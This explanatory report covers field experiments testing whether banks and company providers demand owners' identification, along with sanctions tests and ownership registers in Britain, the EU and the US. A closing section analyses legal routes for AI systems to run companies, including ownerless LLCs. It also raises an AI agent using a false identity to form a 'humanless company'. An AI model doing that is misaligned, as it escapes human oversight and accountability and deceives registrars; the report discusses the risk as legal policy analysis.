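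Lying to a bank in writing can be a crime, so this experiment could not use invented consultants as the earlier one had. Instead, a research assistant wrote under their real name on behalf of a real consultancy owned by one of the three professors. The assistant asked what an account would cost, how long it would take to open and what documents the bank would need. Each email put the firm's recent business at more than $500,000, more than $3 million or more than $30 million, chosen at random. All three figures were true, since the professor had brought in over $30 million in research grants. The email left out only that the enquiry was part of a study.

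Half of the emails contained nothing else. The rest added one or more of five sentences, which cited the international standard, mentioned penalties, appealed to the firm's good reputation, referred to the country's own central bank, or said that the owner would not reveal his identity because secrecy was of the utmost importance. The last of these seems to conflict with the claim that the emails were truthful, because the researchers planned to open some of the accounts, and the owner would presumably have had to identify himself to do so.

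The researchers also changed what counted as compliance. In 2011 and 2012, a provider was fully compliant only if it asked for certified identification. In the new study, asking for the owner's photo identification, certified or not, or asking to meet him was enough. A bank that asked only for the research assistant's passport counted as non-compliant.

### How the banks answered

Banks replied to 3,532 emails, or 22.7%. Financier Worldwide's *Financial institutions* reports that one bank in 30 did not comply with the rules. If this is a share of all emails, as the magazine's figure for a related test of providers appears to be, banks made an offer without identifying the owner in response to about 520 emails, or roughly 15% of those they answered. The other replies, about 19% of all emails, were refusals or requests for the owner's identification. The 2021 draft gives the split between refusals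 and requests only in charts.

One in 30 is well below the 8 to 9% of approaches that had produced an anonymous company a decade earlier, even though the new definition of non-compliance is broader. So banks were probably a stronger barrier than providers, but not an insurmountable one. At these rates, someone would need, on average, about 12 emails to find an anonymous company and then 30 to find an account, or about 42 in total.

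Most of the silence seems to have had little to do with suspicion. Before the experiment, the researchers sent every bank a harmless question about whether it served international customers, and about 75% did not answer, close to the 77% that ignored the real emails. The researchers then telephoned 95 of the silent banks, and more than three-quarters were unreachable on the numbers they had published.

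*Testing the Effectiveness of Targeted Financial Sanctions on Russia* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2022), a companion paper, has the best figures for providers. In some of the emails, the customer had the name of a Russian official under "Magnitsky" sanctions, which bar firms from doing business with listed people. The results are for countries with Magnitsky laws between November 2019 and December 2020, and they combine requests for companies with requests for bank accounts.

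| Provider's response | Ordinary names | Sanctioned names |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 2,684 (75.6%) | 183 (77.5%) |
| Refused | 463 (13.0%) | 32 (13.6%) |
| Asked for the owner's identification | 246 (6.9%) | 11 (4.7%) |
| Did not ask for it | 147 (4.1%) | 10 (4.2%) |
| All approaches | 3,552 | 236 |

(The outcomes for ordinary names add up to 12 fewer than the total.) Of the providers willing to serve an ordinary customer, 37% did not insist on identifying the owner. The sanctioned officials did about as well as everyone else, although a Google search for any of their names showed the sanctions on the first page of results. With only 236 such emails, their true rate of anonymous offers could be from about 2% to 7%, but a working sanctions regime should have brought it close to zero.

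### Small effects of risk and none of reward

Before the results were known, the researchers asked 116 scholars of international political economy to predict them. The scholars expected banks to react strongly to risk, but they were mostly wrong.

Two of the warnings did have a clear effect. Banks refused the Pakistani customers more often than the Australian and New Zealand ones, and also refused more often when the email demanded secrecy. In both cases they made fewer offers, with or without a request for identification. Findley and colleagues conclude that banks either accept or reject risky customers instead of looking at them more closely, as they are supposed to. As with the corruption emails of 2011 and 2012, fewer requests for passports don't mean that banks lowered their standards, because some had turned the customer away.

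The other effects were weaker. Companies from the British Virgin Islands and Seychelles got fewer requests for identification, but not clearly more refusals. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* describes the effect of these two havens on the number of replies as almost nil. Every other group of companies, even the British and American ones, got fewer replies than the Australian and New Zealand ones, so banks may have been reacting to something other than risk.

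Providers reacted even less than banks to the customer's home country. They ignored Pakistani customers more often but otherwise treated them much like the rest. They were less likely to make a non-compliant offer when the company came from a corrupt country or the email cited the international standard. A similar reminder had no effect in 2011 and 2012, in emails that also asked to get round the rule. But with dozens of comparisons, a few would look significant by chance.

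Turnover had no significant effect on any outcome. Banks were no more willing to accept a firm with $30 million of business than one with $500,000, and no more or less likely to check who owned it.

In a 2021 draft, Findley, Nielson and Sharman called banks "remarkably insensitive to risk". The abstract of their *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?*, which accompanies the published article, calls banks "moderately responsive to risk", though not to reward, and describes the effects as small. The later wording fits the results better, since banks backed away from the two most alarming kinds of customer.

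### Do banks follow a script?

Findley and colleagues think that banks respond to customers by following "organizational scripts", which are standard routines for recognising and answering a type of request. An employee who receives an email from an unknown foreign company treats it as a request for a new corporate account and sends the usual list of documents. Banks write manuals and checklists so that staff will not improvise, and many of the replies looked like templates. The risk-based approach requires the same staff to judge each customer individually, which a checklist discourages.

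The researchers compared this explanation with two others. The first is that banks weigh risk against reward, in which case they should have avoided the dangerous companies and competed for the rich ones. Even if banks didn't care about crime and only wanted the fees, the $30 million company should have done better than the $500,000 one. The second explanation comes from behavioural economics, which studies how people's decisions depart from such calculations. Findley and colleagues find that it fits some of the results but sometimes predicts larger effects than they saw.

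One of the draft's predictions counts against the script explanation. If large, heavily regulated organisations depend on scripts the most, small providers, some of them one-person businesses, should have reacted to risk much more than banks did, but they reacted less. A cost-benefit account had predicted something closer to this result, because regulators rarely punish providers. It had also predicted that providers would care about money.

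Another, more ordinary explanation is that a bank may send every enquirer the same list and assess the risk only once it has an application. The emails would then not have tested the bank's compliance checks. The researchers planned to open some accounts, wire money between them and send someone to seven financial centres, which would better test what happens after the first reply.

The warning signs may also have been weaker than FATF's manuals suggest. A development consultancy has legitimate reasons to incorporate in Bangladesh. Banks may doubt a large turnover that a stranger mentions in an email, and may see it as a risk as well as an attraction, since more money means more to launder.

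The low reply rate also makes every effect smaller. If only 25 banks in 100 answer such emails, and a risky company deters one in five of those, the reply rate falls by just five percentage points. An experiment of this size could probably detect a fall of about three points, so the researchers can rule out widespread rejection of risky companies more confidently than occasional rejection.

Findley and colleagues wrote to providers again in May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and found them far less likely to answer the sanctioned officials. According to UT Austin News' *Sanctions Against Russians Twice as Effective Since Ukraine Invasion* (2023), such an official needed an average of 14 enquiries to get an anonymous company in 2020 and twice as many by mid-2022. The sanctions law had not changed. Replies also fell in countries without Magnitsky laws, though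 by less.

So the cause of providers' indifference in 2020 was not permanent. The change is compatible with the idea that providers follow scripts, because a firm can add "no Russians" to its checklist, but an explanation that fits both indifference and a sudden reaction is hard to disprove. The ordinary customers in the test were Australians, New Zealanders and Britons, with no unsanctioned Russians for comparison, so nobody can tell whether providers had begun to check the sanctions lists or had stopped answering Russians altogether. The researchers did not repeat the test on banks because impersonating someone to a bank is a crime.

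### A passport does not prove ownership

About a third of the replies that asked for identification did not say that it had to be the owner's. The emails came from an assistant who represented the company but did not own it, so a bank that answered "send us a copy of your passport" might have been asking for the assistant's passport. The researchers wrote back to clarify, and counted the bank as non-compliant if it never asked for the owner's identification.

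To identify a company's owner, a bank must verify a person's identity and then establish that this person really owns or controls the company. A passport proves identity, but not ownership or control. The director of SP Trading, the company in the Bangkok arms case, was a real person who could have produced a genuine passport, but it would not have helped a bank identify the men behind the flight.

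The earlier experiments could not test whether providers would notice a stand-in for the real owner, because the invented customer always presented himself as the owner. The providers counted as compliant in those experiments had asked for the right kind of document.

The second step is difficult because no government issues a certificate of real ownership. Someone can control a company through a private contract, a power of attorney, a loan or a relative's loyalty, and none of these has to appear in the papers that a bank sees. *Common Typologies of Abuse of Legal Persons and Arrangements*, guidance from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, describes a Russian state agency that hired two companies to write software, though neither had the expertise. Much of the money went into foreign shell companies, property and luxury goods. The man behind the scheme was the brother of an agency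 official. He had transferred one company to complicit associates, the other belonged on paper to people who drew a salary from it, and all of these owners could have passed an identity check.

A bank can look for signs of a stand-in, such as an "owner" who can't explain the business or payments that always benefit somebody else. Spotting these takes judgement and often months of transactions, while collecting a passport copy is a single checklist item. Findley and colleagues suggest that this may be why so many replies asked for nothing beyond a passport copy.

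In *Signatures for Sale*, a World Bank report that draws on thousands of emailed requests for shell companies, Nielson and Sharman (2022) call nominees a major but underappreciated weakness in the rules on ownership. They recommend stronger regulation and better enforcement, and want evaluators to look at several countries together, since a nominee, a company and its owner may each be in a different country. Singapore has adopted one possible remedy, requiring companies to keep registers of their nominees and report changes to a central register, according to *Registers of Nominee Directors (ROND) & Nominee Shareholders (RONS)* from ACRA, the country's company regulator. This helps with professional nominees, who have a business to protect, but a relative or employee secretly standing in for the owner is unlikely to register.

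## Have stricter ownership laws made anonymous companies harder to get?

By 2021, stricter laws had not made anonymous companies noticeably harder to get. When Findley, Nielson and Sharman repeated their global experiment in 2020 and 2021, 10% of their emails brought an offer to set up a company without identification, compared with 8.7% a decade earlier. They wrote to a different set of firms, so the rise may mean little, but a large improvement would probably have been visible. The reforms most likely to change the result came later. Britain began checking the identity of company directors in late 2025. The United States started an ownership register in 2024 but exempted almost every company from it the following year.

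### The same question ten years later

For the repeat, the researchers searched the web again and found more than 6,000 providers. They set many aside for the experiment on bank accounts. By October 2021 they had sent the others just over 5,400 emails asking for a company. The emails closely followed the earlier design, except that each provider got at least three instead of two. The table shows the results that Findley and colleagues reported in 2022, with some shares calculated from them.

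| Outcome | 2011–12 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of all approaches** | | |
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused to serve the client | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Asked for certified identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Asked for weaker identification | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Asked for no identification | 8.7% | 10.0% |
| **Share of replies** | | |
| Asked for no identification | 22% | 26% |
| Offered a company below the full standard | 48% | 49% |
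| **Share of providers willing to go ahead** | | |
| Asked for no identification | 30% | 40% |

(The published outcomes for 2020–21 add up to 101.1%, so at least one of them must be slightly off.)

The Dodgy Shopping Count fell from about 11 approaches per offer to 10. Findley and colleagues say this difference may be too small to mean much. If every email were an independent test, chance would produce a difference this large only about one time in 100. But the researchers wrote to each firm several times, and a firm that asks for nothing once will probably ask for nothing again. If firms always gave the same answer, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in ten.

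The fall in full compliance is much too big to be due to chance, even on that cautious assumption, but its meaning is less clear. Demands for certified identification fell by about four percentage points, and refusals rose by the same amount. Some providers that would once have asked a stranger for a certified passport copy may now turn him away, perhaps because checking foreign customers has become more trouble than it is worth. In that case, the compliance rate has fallen without anonymous companies becoming easier to get. The totals are also consistent with strict firms relaxing their demands while other firms began refusing.

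The paper's claim that things are "getting worse rather than better" is therefore too strong. Its more modest conclusion, that it is hard to argue the rules became more effective, is better supported. If a reform had halved the rate of offers without identification, to about 4%, a sample of this size would have shown the drop clearly, unless the new list happened to contain much laxer firms.

### How much the list of firms matters

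Stricter ownership laws may have made anonymous companies harder to get, but the later web search for providers was more thorough, which may have brought in more small firms that serve only local customers and never answer foreigners. Some providers had also closed, including Mossack Fonseca, the Panamanian law firm whose files became the Panama Papers, and others had opened.

In 2011–12, roughly 9% of approaches in the US sample and 8% in the international sample led to an offer without identification, so a change in the mix of American and other firms could not by itself have produced a rate of 10%.

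A change in the mix of countries in the international sample could have shifted the worldwide results even if no firm had changed its behaviour. About a quarter of the sample's firms were in tax havens, a quarter in OECD countries and half in developing countries. If the havens' share had dropped to a tenth and OECD firms had taken their place, then at the 2011–12 rates, offers without identification would have risen from 8.4% to 9.6% of approaches, and demands for certified documents would have fallen from about 17% to 14%. The paper gives only worldwide totals for 2020–21, so readers can't correct for such a shift or see whether any particular country improved.

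The totals were also provisional. The paper's text reports 821 non-compliant replies from 18,710 approaches to providers, including requests for bank accounts. That is 4.4%, but the paper's table gives 7.3% for what appears to be the same group. The later publications from this period of testing concentrate on nominees, sanctions and banks.

### Do countries with better laws have more careful providers?

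Comparing countries at a single point in time avoids the problem of the changing list. If ownership laws work, providers in countries with stricter laws should ask for identification more often.

Allred and colleagues tested this with FATF's grades. FATF inspects each country and grades it on every Recommendation as non-compliant, partially compliant, largely compliant or compliant. Three of the Recommendations then in force dealt with company ownership. Recommendation 5 required banks to identify their customers, Recommendation 12 extended that duty to other businesses, including providers, and Recommendation 33 required governments to be able to find a company's real owner.

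| Recommendation | Countries graded | Non-compliant | Partially compliant | Largely compliant | Compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (banks) | 156 | 72 | 71 | 13 | 0 |
| 12 (providers and others) | 162 | 114 | 44 | 4 | 0 |
| 33 (finding the owner) | 160 | 49 | 85 | 20 | 6 |

A country's grades on Recommendations 5 and 12 predicted virtually nothing about how its providers would behave. The grade on Recommendation 33 was a statistically significant predictor, but it accounted for less than 4% of the variation.

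Countries' grades on Recommendation 12, the rule the experiment tested, did not predict providers' conduct. This is a strong reason not to use FATF's grades as a guide to that conduct, but a weaker reason to think the law makes no difference. Because 70% of countries had the lowest grade and nearly all the rest had the next one up, the grade could hardly separate good countries from bad. It also covered casinos, estate agents and lawyers, so a country could fail because of its estate agents.

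Findley and colleagues got a better fit from the Regulation of Illicit Financial Flows (RIFF) dataset, which records the laws of 61 jurisdictions for each year from 1990 to 2015. It covers bank secrecy, customer checks, bearer shares, ownership registration and several other subjects. They combined these measures into one score using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds the pattern the measures have most in common, so they didn't have to decide how much each law should count.

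Findley and colleagues then compared each jurisdiction's 2010 score with how well its providers had complied, leaving out places with fewer than ten replies. The score accounted for 17% of the variation in compliance (r² = 0.17). They call this relatively strong, which is generous given that 83% of the variation is unexplained. Their chart names 22 jurisdictions. If those are all the jurisdictions compared, chance alone would produce a link at least this strong about one time in 17.

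The figures of 4% and 17% are not directly comparable either. RIFF covers important financial centres, while the FATF grades cover most of the world. Allred and colleagues also appear to have predicted what individual firms did, whereas the RIFF comparison uses national averages, which are easier to predict because differences between firms cancel out.

The United States was by far the most important outlier, as its providers behaved much worse than its laws would suggest. A likely reason is that the score gives a country credit for its laws against money laundering and terrorist financing and its rules on banks, none of which required an American provider to ask for a passport. British providers also behaved somewhat worse than their country's laws would suggest.

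The dataset supports the idea that outside pressure made the offshore centres stricter. In 1990, every country would have scored badly by today's standards. By 2000, most large developed economies had improved while the offshore centres lagged behind, but by 2015 many offshore centres had stricter laws on paper than most onshore countries. The lowest-scoring countries in 2015 still scored higher than most of the top scorers in 1990.

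This makes the flat result between 2011 and 2021 more surprising, because RIFF shows a burst of new ownership laws in 2012 and 2013, right after the first global experiment. One explanation is that strict laws and careful providers share a cause, such as a regulator that inspects firms and can take away their licences. If so, a new law without such a regulator would do little. FATF's leaders had similar doubts about what the rules achieved. David Lewis, then its executive secretary, said that "everyone is doing badly", even if some were doing less badly than others.

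### Registers that anyone could fill in

The most prominent reform of the 2010s was the register of beneficial owners, in which companies must name the person who really controls them as well as the legal owner. Britain and the European Union promoted these registers and made false statements in them an offence.

At first nobody checked the entries. The British register included a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven, and a Mr XXXXXX. Global Witness analysed the register and found more systematic signs of trouble:

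- 336,224 companies stated that they had no beneficial owner, which is legal if nobody owns more than 25%.
- 6,711 companies had an owner who controlled more than 100 companies, and who might therefore be a nominee.
- 487 companies belonged to circular structures in which they seemed to control themselves.

Most of these entries could be true. A company with five equal shareholders has no owner above the 25% threshold, and some investors do own a hundred companies. But an owner who wanted to stay hidden could make the same claims, and the registry did not ask for proof.

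An unverified register would not have changed what the experiments measured, because a provider could form a company and enter whatever name the customer gave without asking for a document. Findley and colleagues leave open whether the mismatch is a flaw in their experiment, in unverified registers or in both.

An unchecked register does little to stop a criminal who is willing to lie. It may still help with careless or reluctant owners, because some will give their real names rather than commit an offence. An open register also lets outsiders look for suspicious patterns, as Global Witness did, but this can make a country with an open register look worse than one with a closed register. BNN Bloomberg's *Financial crime watchdog calls for countries to come clean on shell companies* (2025) cites a 2023 Moody's study of 472 million companies, which found that nearly 20 million had at least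 one possible sign of being a shell. Britain had by far the most warning signs, perhaps partly because anyone can read its register.

### Britain starts checking identities

*Beneficial Ownership Taking the Extra Step to Data Accuracy* (2023), from ACAMS, an association of anti-money-laundering specialists, lists several ways governments can verify a company's owners: checks when the company is formed, automatic comparison with other government databases, the registry's own internal controls, and the use of banks and regulated professionals. Only a check at formation can prevent a customer from getting a new company under a false name. The other methods may reveal the false name later, but by then the owner may have used the company and abandoned it.

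Britain has now introduced such a check. Since 18 November 2025, Companies House, the national registry, has required new directors to verify their identity under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. People who control a company must do the same shortly after they appear on the register, and existing directors and owners had a one-year transition period. They can verify their identity through a government service or an authorised provider, which must be supervised for anti-money-laundering compliance.

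This reform would probably have changed the British results more than any other since the experiments began. An invented consultant like "Lennart Andersson" could not have passed the check, so he could not have become the director of an English company. A provider that answered his email would have had to mention the requirement at some point or lose the sale.

A repeat of the experiment might still miss some of the improvement. If a provider asked for no identification but told the customer to verify his identity with the government, the provider would count as non-compliant under the old coding rules, even though the customer could not get the company anonymously. The researchers would have to record what the whole process required, including the registry's checks.

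The check also leaves some ways to get an anonymous company. British providers in Sharman's first test sold companies from many other jurisdictions, and Companies House does not verify the directors of a company registered in, say, Belize unless the company has some connection with Britain. A customer could also buy an English company with a nominee director and name a stand-in as its owner, and both could pass because they are real people. Verification proves that the person on the register exists and agreed to be there, but someone else may still be in charge. It does make stand-ins harder to use, since somebody must now put a real identity at risk for each company.

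### Europe's registers

A 2015 European Union directive required member states to keep ownership registers, and a 2018 directive opened them to the general public. In November 2022, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the general public's right of access because it interfered too much with owners' privacy. Journalists and campaigners can still apply for access if they show a legitimate interest.

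European laws adopted in 2024 go further by requiring the bodies that run the registers to verify what companies submit. A regulation that applies from July 2027 will also impose the same customer checks on providers in every member state, without needing national legislation.

The public's loss of access to the register would not affect a test of providers, because the test measures whether they ask to see their customers' documents. The regulation could affect the results, but mainly where inspectors enforce it, because British providers did badly even though the 2005 directive had already imposed a similar duty.

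Switzerland, which is outside the EU, planned its own register, but BNN Bloomberg reports that its parliament left foundations and associations out of it in June 2025. The government had warned that excluding them would cast doubt on the country's commitment to fighting money laundering.

### The American register and its exemptions

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act on 1 January 2021, while the researchers were still sending their emails. It required the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, to build a national register of beneficial owners for police and other authorities. The Act exempted 23 kinds of organisation, largely because they already reported similar information to a regulator. Reporting began on 1 January 2024.

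A company had to report each owner's name, date of birth and address, along with the number and an image of a passport, driver's licence or similar document. This could have changed the experiment's American results, because a provider that offered to file the report for its customer would have needed a scan of the customer's document, and so would have been classed as partially compliant instead of non-compliant. But the duty fell on the company and applied after it was formed, so a provider could also sell the company and leave the report to the buyer. FinCEN did not verify what companies submitted.

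The Act was in force too briefly to show its effects. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States and every American owner. GAO's *Corporate Transparency* (2026) found that this removed over 99% of the entities that previously had to report. On 11 August 2026, the government made the exemption permanent. In U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that this would relieve millions of law-abiding business owners without compromising national security.

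Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in the United States must still report their owners, and they have to name only the foreign ones. A company that an American provider forms in the United States for a foreign customer is exempt, because the exemption depends on where the company was formed, not who owns it.

Reporting ownership burdens small businesses, and most of the companies concerned have nothing to hide. But GAO, the auditor that described the same gap in 2006, concluded that the exemption may prolong the risks from shell companies. Most states require companies to file reports that may name directors or managers, but these people need not be the owners. GAO recommended that Treasury identify ways to address the risk, and Treasury disagreed.

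New York tried to fill part of the gap with its LLC Transparency Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers limited liability companies, a common form for American shells. The Act borrowed its definitions from the federal law, so the federal exemption for domestic companies could have excluded them from the New York law too. The legislature passed an amendment to keep them in, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in December 2025. The Act therefore applies only to companies formed outside the United States that register to do business in New York, and would not have affected a provider in Albany that sold a New York company to one of the invented consultants.

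### Deleting the files

FinCEN also plans to delete what Americans have already reported. *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) quotes FinCEN as saying that it received about 15 million reports from domestic companies before the exemption. That is less than half of the 32 million companies the government originally meant to cover, though court orders suspended the deadline for part of the time. FinCEN gives privacy, information security and public trust as its reasons for the deletion. It has asked the National Archives for permission to delete the reports, and the public comment period closed on 30 November 2026.

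The attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued in federal court in Oregon on 27 October. According to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*, they argue that FinCEN had no authority to exempt nearly every company Congress intended to cover, and they want the court to stop the deletion while the case proceeds. The exemptions remain in force for now. An appeals court has upheld the Act itself, as FACT Coalition's *U.S. Court of Appeals Upholds the Corporate Transparency Act* reports, but that ruling does not settle whether Treasury could exempt almost everyone from the register.

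Nobody checked the reports, so they may contain many errors, but they would still give an investigator somewhere to start. If the states win after FinCEN has deleted the reports, companies would have to submit them all again.

### FATF's verdict on the United States

FATF's grade for the United States improved after these changes in the law. *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016) described serious gaps that kept the authorities from getting accurate ownership information in time. In March 2024, three months after reporting began, FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) raised the country's grade on company ownership from non-compliant to largely compliant.

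FATF (2026) published its next full evaluation on 1 December 2026, after an inspection in March. It lowered the grade for the law by one step, to partially compliant, after a two-step rise in 2024. FATF also rates how well each country's system works in practice, and it rated the United States "Low" on ownership transparency, as it had in 2016. The 2024 upgrade illustrates why grades for the law predict so little. FATF gave it for a new legal duty, before anyone could know whether companies would report truthfully.

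According to Pycraft's account of the evaluation, FATF found that the register excludes domestic companies and American owners and that nobody checks what companies submit. It compares an estimated 11,667 foreign companies reporting each year with the 32 million companies that the original rule would have covered. This exaggerates the drop somewhat, because the first number is yearly and the second is a total, but GAO's figure of over 99% also indicates a very large drop.

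FATF otherwise judged the American system favourably, calling it "mature and highly capable" and rating it high or substantial on nine of eleven measures of effectiveness. It accepted that the authorities can identify owners in complex investigations, but found that they cannot do so systematically because information is scattered and access is slow. FATF's finding matches the experiments' results on the one thing they tested, which was whether the owner's identity would be on file.

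FATF's revised standard of 2022 calls for verified information, but it would change a provider's reply only after a government had made it a legal duty and enforced it. FATF has given the United States three years to carry out a list of actions, including ending the exemption for American owners and making accurate information on domestic companies available to federal authorities. The United States is not on the "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring, so it faces much less pressure than the tax havens did after 2000.

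Its other "Low" rating was for the supervision of non-financial businesses. Lawyers, accountants and company service providers in the United States still have no comprehensive duty to guard against money laundering. Restoring the register would give the federal government more owners' names, but an American provider could still sell a company without seeing the customer's identity documents if it left the customer to file the ownership report.

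## Can an AI system control a company under existing law?

An AI system can already run a company if a person or another company owns it. The AI system can't own the company itself, because the law does not recognise AI systems as persons. Lawyers disagree about whether an American company could have no human owner at all and be run entirely by software. If it could, better enforcement alone would not make the company traceable, because passport checks and ownership registers work only if there is a human to identify.

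### Three kinds of AI-run company

The simplest way for an AI system to control a company is for a human owner to let it run the business. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, an experimental shop that opened in San Francisco in April 2026. An AI agent called Luna chooses the shop's stock, sets its prices and hires its staff. An owner who gives an AI system this role can still overrule it or switch it off.

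A human may also own a company on paper but have no say in it, because its internal rules or a private contract leave every decision to software. In the Bangkok arms case, SP Trading's only director was a cook who fronted for other people. Someone who fronted for software would look much the same to a registrar.

Finally, a company might have no human owner, not even a nominal one.

### Bayern's company without an owner

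Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that US law already permits a company with no owners. He first proposed the idea in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), after Bitcoin had made it easier for software to hold and spend money without a bank. He defended it against critics in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019).

The argument concerns the limited liability company, or LLC. Its owners, called members, govern it through an operating agreement, a private contract that outsiders rarely see. In Bayern's scheme, a founder forms an LLC as its only member and adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular software system determines. The founder transfers the software and its hardware to the company and then withdraws. This leaves the company with no members, but the agreement still binds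 it to follow the software.

The company is already a legal person, so software can control it without becoming one. The software needs only a contract that gives its outputs legal effect. In *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2016), Bayern calls agreements "isomorphic with algorithms," meaning that a contract can attach a legal consequence to any observable state of a program. The program could be as simple as an online broker for cloud storage. It would need a way to get a lawyer, though, since a company that ignores a lawsuit can lose by default.

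The scheme depends on how much freedom state statutes give the operating agreement, and on what happens when the last member leaves:

- Delaware's stated policy is "to give the maximum effect to the principle of freedom of contract" in LLC agreements.
- Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law for the states, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members. Minnesota's version refers to "90 consecutive days during which the company has no members". Bayern reads the model law's limit as a default that the operating agreement can change.
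- Virginia's statute provides for an LLC with "no members as of the commencement of its existence" and sets no default deadline for replacing a last member who leaves.
- In New York, an LLC dissolves "at any time there are no members", but the same section goes on to list exceptions.

Bayern also has fallback designs in case a court requires an LLC to have members. Two LLCs could each be the other's only member, so that neither has a human owner. Alternatively, the members could be humans who have no power over the company. In one of his examples, 1,000 strangers each accept a small payment to become members, any change needs 990 votes, and 20 of the members have promised always to vote no. At most 980 members could vote yes, so the software keeps control of the company.

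Only one state would need to allow ownerless LLCs, because American courts generally judge a company's internal affairs by the law of the state where it was formed. If Virginia did, a court in Ohio would normally accept such an LLC as a company.

### Would the courts allow it?

Bayern's main critic on this point is Matthew Scherer, who argued in a series of blog posts and a 2019 article that courts would not let an LLC continue once its only member had left. By Bayern's account, Scherer relies first on the definition of an LLC. New York defines it as an organization "of one or more persons", so in Scherer's view "an LLC ceases to be an LLC once it becomes memberless". The statutes also refer throughout to members and managers, and New York's statute refers to a manager as "him or her". Scherer takes this wording as a sign that legislators expected humans to be in control. Lynn LoPucki makes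 a separate objection, that such companies would be dangerous.

Bayern replies that New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the section on dissolution lets an LLC exist for a time without members. The drafters of uniform state laws have also had a rule since 1953 against putting substantive provisions in definitions. As for the pronouns, companies have managed other companies in New York for decades.

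Scherer and Bayern also disagree about dissolution. Scherer quotes a 1934 New York ruling that dissolution means a corporation's "utter extinction", but the state's highest court reversed that ruling the following year. Under modern statutes, a dissolved company can still sue and sell property during a winding-up period that can last years. Bayern suggests that software could control the company even during this period.

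Bayern's argument about definitions is stronger than his critics', but his other replies are weaker. He points out that several statutes allow "shelf" LLCs, which lawyers form without members and keep until a client needs one. That refutes the claim that a memberless company is unthinkable, but a company waiting for its first owner is very different from one that trades for years after its last owner has gone. His reply about winding up would leave the software in control only for a limited time, since a company that is winding up is supposed to be closing its affairs.

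Scherer argues more broadly that courts avoid readings of a statute that lead to absurd results. Bayern answers with a hypothetical case in which a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours find out and sue. Bayern asks what wrong they have suffered and who should get the house if the company dissolves. These are good questions, but he has chosen an easy case. An ownerless company seems more likely to end up in court because it owes somebody money or has cheated a customer. That plaintiff would have a real grievance, and the judge would have a reason to ask who was behind the company. Bayern accepts that a state could still regulate, sue or dissolve an ownerless company, and he expects no firm answers until such companies exist.

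According to Government Technology, Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told the state's AI commission that an AI system probably could not start an LLC there because of the "human touches" in the state's rules. Her remark is consistent with Bayern's scheme, which begins with a human founder.

In a short piece for an Oxford law blog, Bayern (2019) wrote that only "a fundamental overhaul of business law" could prevent autonomous companies. This seems too strong for companies with no members. A state could require an LLC to dissolve as soon as it has no human behind it, and forbid the operating agreement from changing that rule, though every state would have to do the same. Bayern's claim is more convincing for companies whose human members are powerless figureheads, because such a rule would not prevent them.

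### Who would the beneficial owner be?

Andres Knobel, who leads research on beneficial ownership at the Tax Justice Network, asked in May 2025 how FATF's tests of ownership and control would apply to a company run by AI.

In many uses of AI, a person still controls the company. Someone who uses AI to forge an identity or set up companies in bulk controls those companies. A founder who programs a company to buy gold below one price and sell it above another also controls it, since the software only carries out the founder's instructions. Knobel sees a new problem when software makes decisions that even its developers can't predict or control. A founder who has no technical knowledge and only pays for the service then has no real influence over the company. The law might still treat the founder as the beneficial owner just for owning the company. But if someone asks an AI system to make money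 and it sets up a company without being told to, that person may not own the company either.

Knobel also gives a reason to doubt that a company with no owner on paper is really ownerless. People have long set up pairs of companies that own each other, much like Bayern's two LLCs. Usually the person who created the pair still runs the bank accounts and signs the contracts, and is therefore the beneficial owner. Anyone investigating an "autonomous" company should look for such a person before concluding that no one controls it.

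Knobel proposes to fix this by adding a third test, under which any human who benefits from an AI-run company, especially financially, counts as a beneficial owner. Colombia's definition already includes benefits such as the right to receive dividends. The table applies each test to the three kinds of company.

| Test | Human owner lets AI run the company | Human owner in name only | No human owner |
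|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The owner | The figurehead | Nobody |
| Control | The owner, if able to overrule the AI | Nobody, unless someone secretly directs it | Nobody, unless the founder is secretly in charge |
| Benefit | The owner | Whoever receives the money | Whoever receives the money, if anyone does |

The benefit test would identify the most likely offender, a person who hides behind software to collect the profits. Applying it would require much more information than a passport copy, including details of the company's bank accounts and outgoing payments. The test also needs a threshold, because "any human who is in some way benefitting" would include Luna's shop assistants. It would not identify anyone if the company spent all its earnings on more computing power.

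A rule that requires only disclosure of who owns or controls a company can fail in two ways. If the company uses a figurehead, a provider that files that person's genuine passport has apparently complied. If the company has no owner, there is no correct name to file, but this may not attract attention because so many companies on the British register have already stated that they have no beneficial owner. Delaware does not require founders to give the state an owner's name. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) note in *How to Count AIs* that a founder there must supply only details of the company's registered office and agent, and the federal register now exempts companies formed in the United States.

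Knobel proposed a more direct solution in ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025). He worries that an AI agent could use a false identity to form or buy what he calls a "humanless company". No punishment would deter the agent, he argues, since "there is no 'jail' for AI". He wants the law to require every company to have at least one human, preferably a resident of the country, who would prove their identity in person and answer for any harm if nobody else could. A new check would follow each change of ownership, and online formation would stop until governments could tell real applicants from AI-generated ones.

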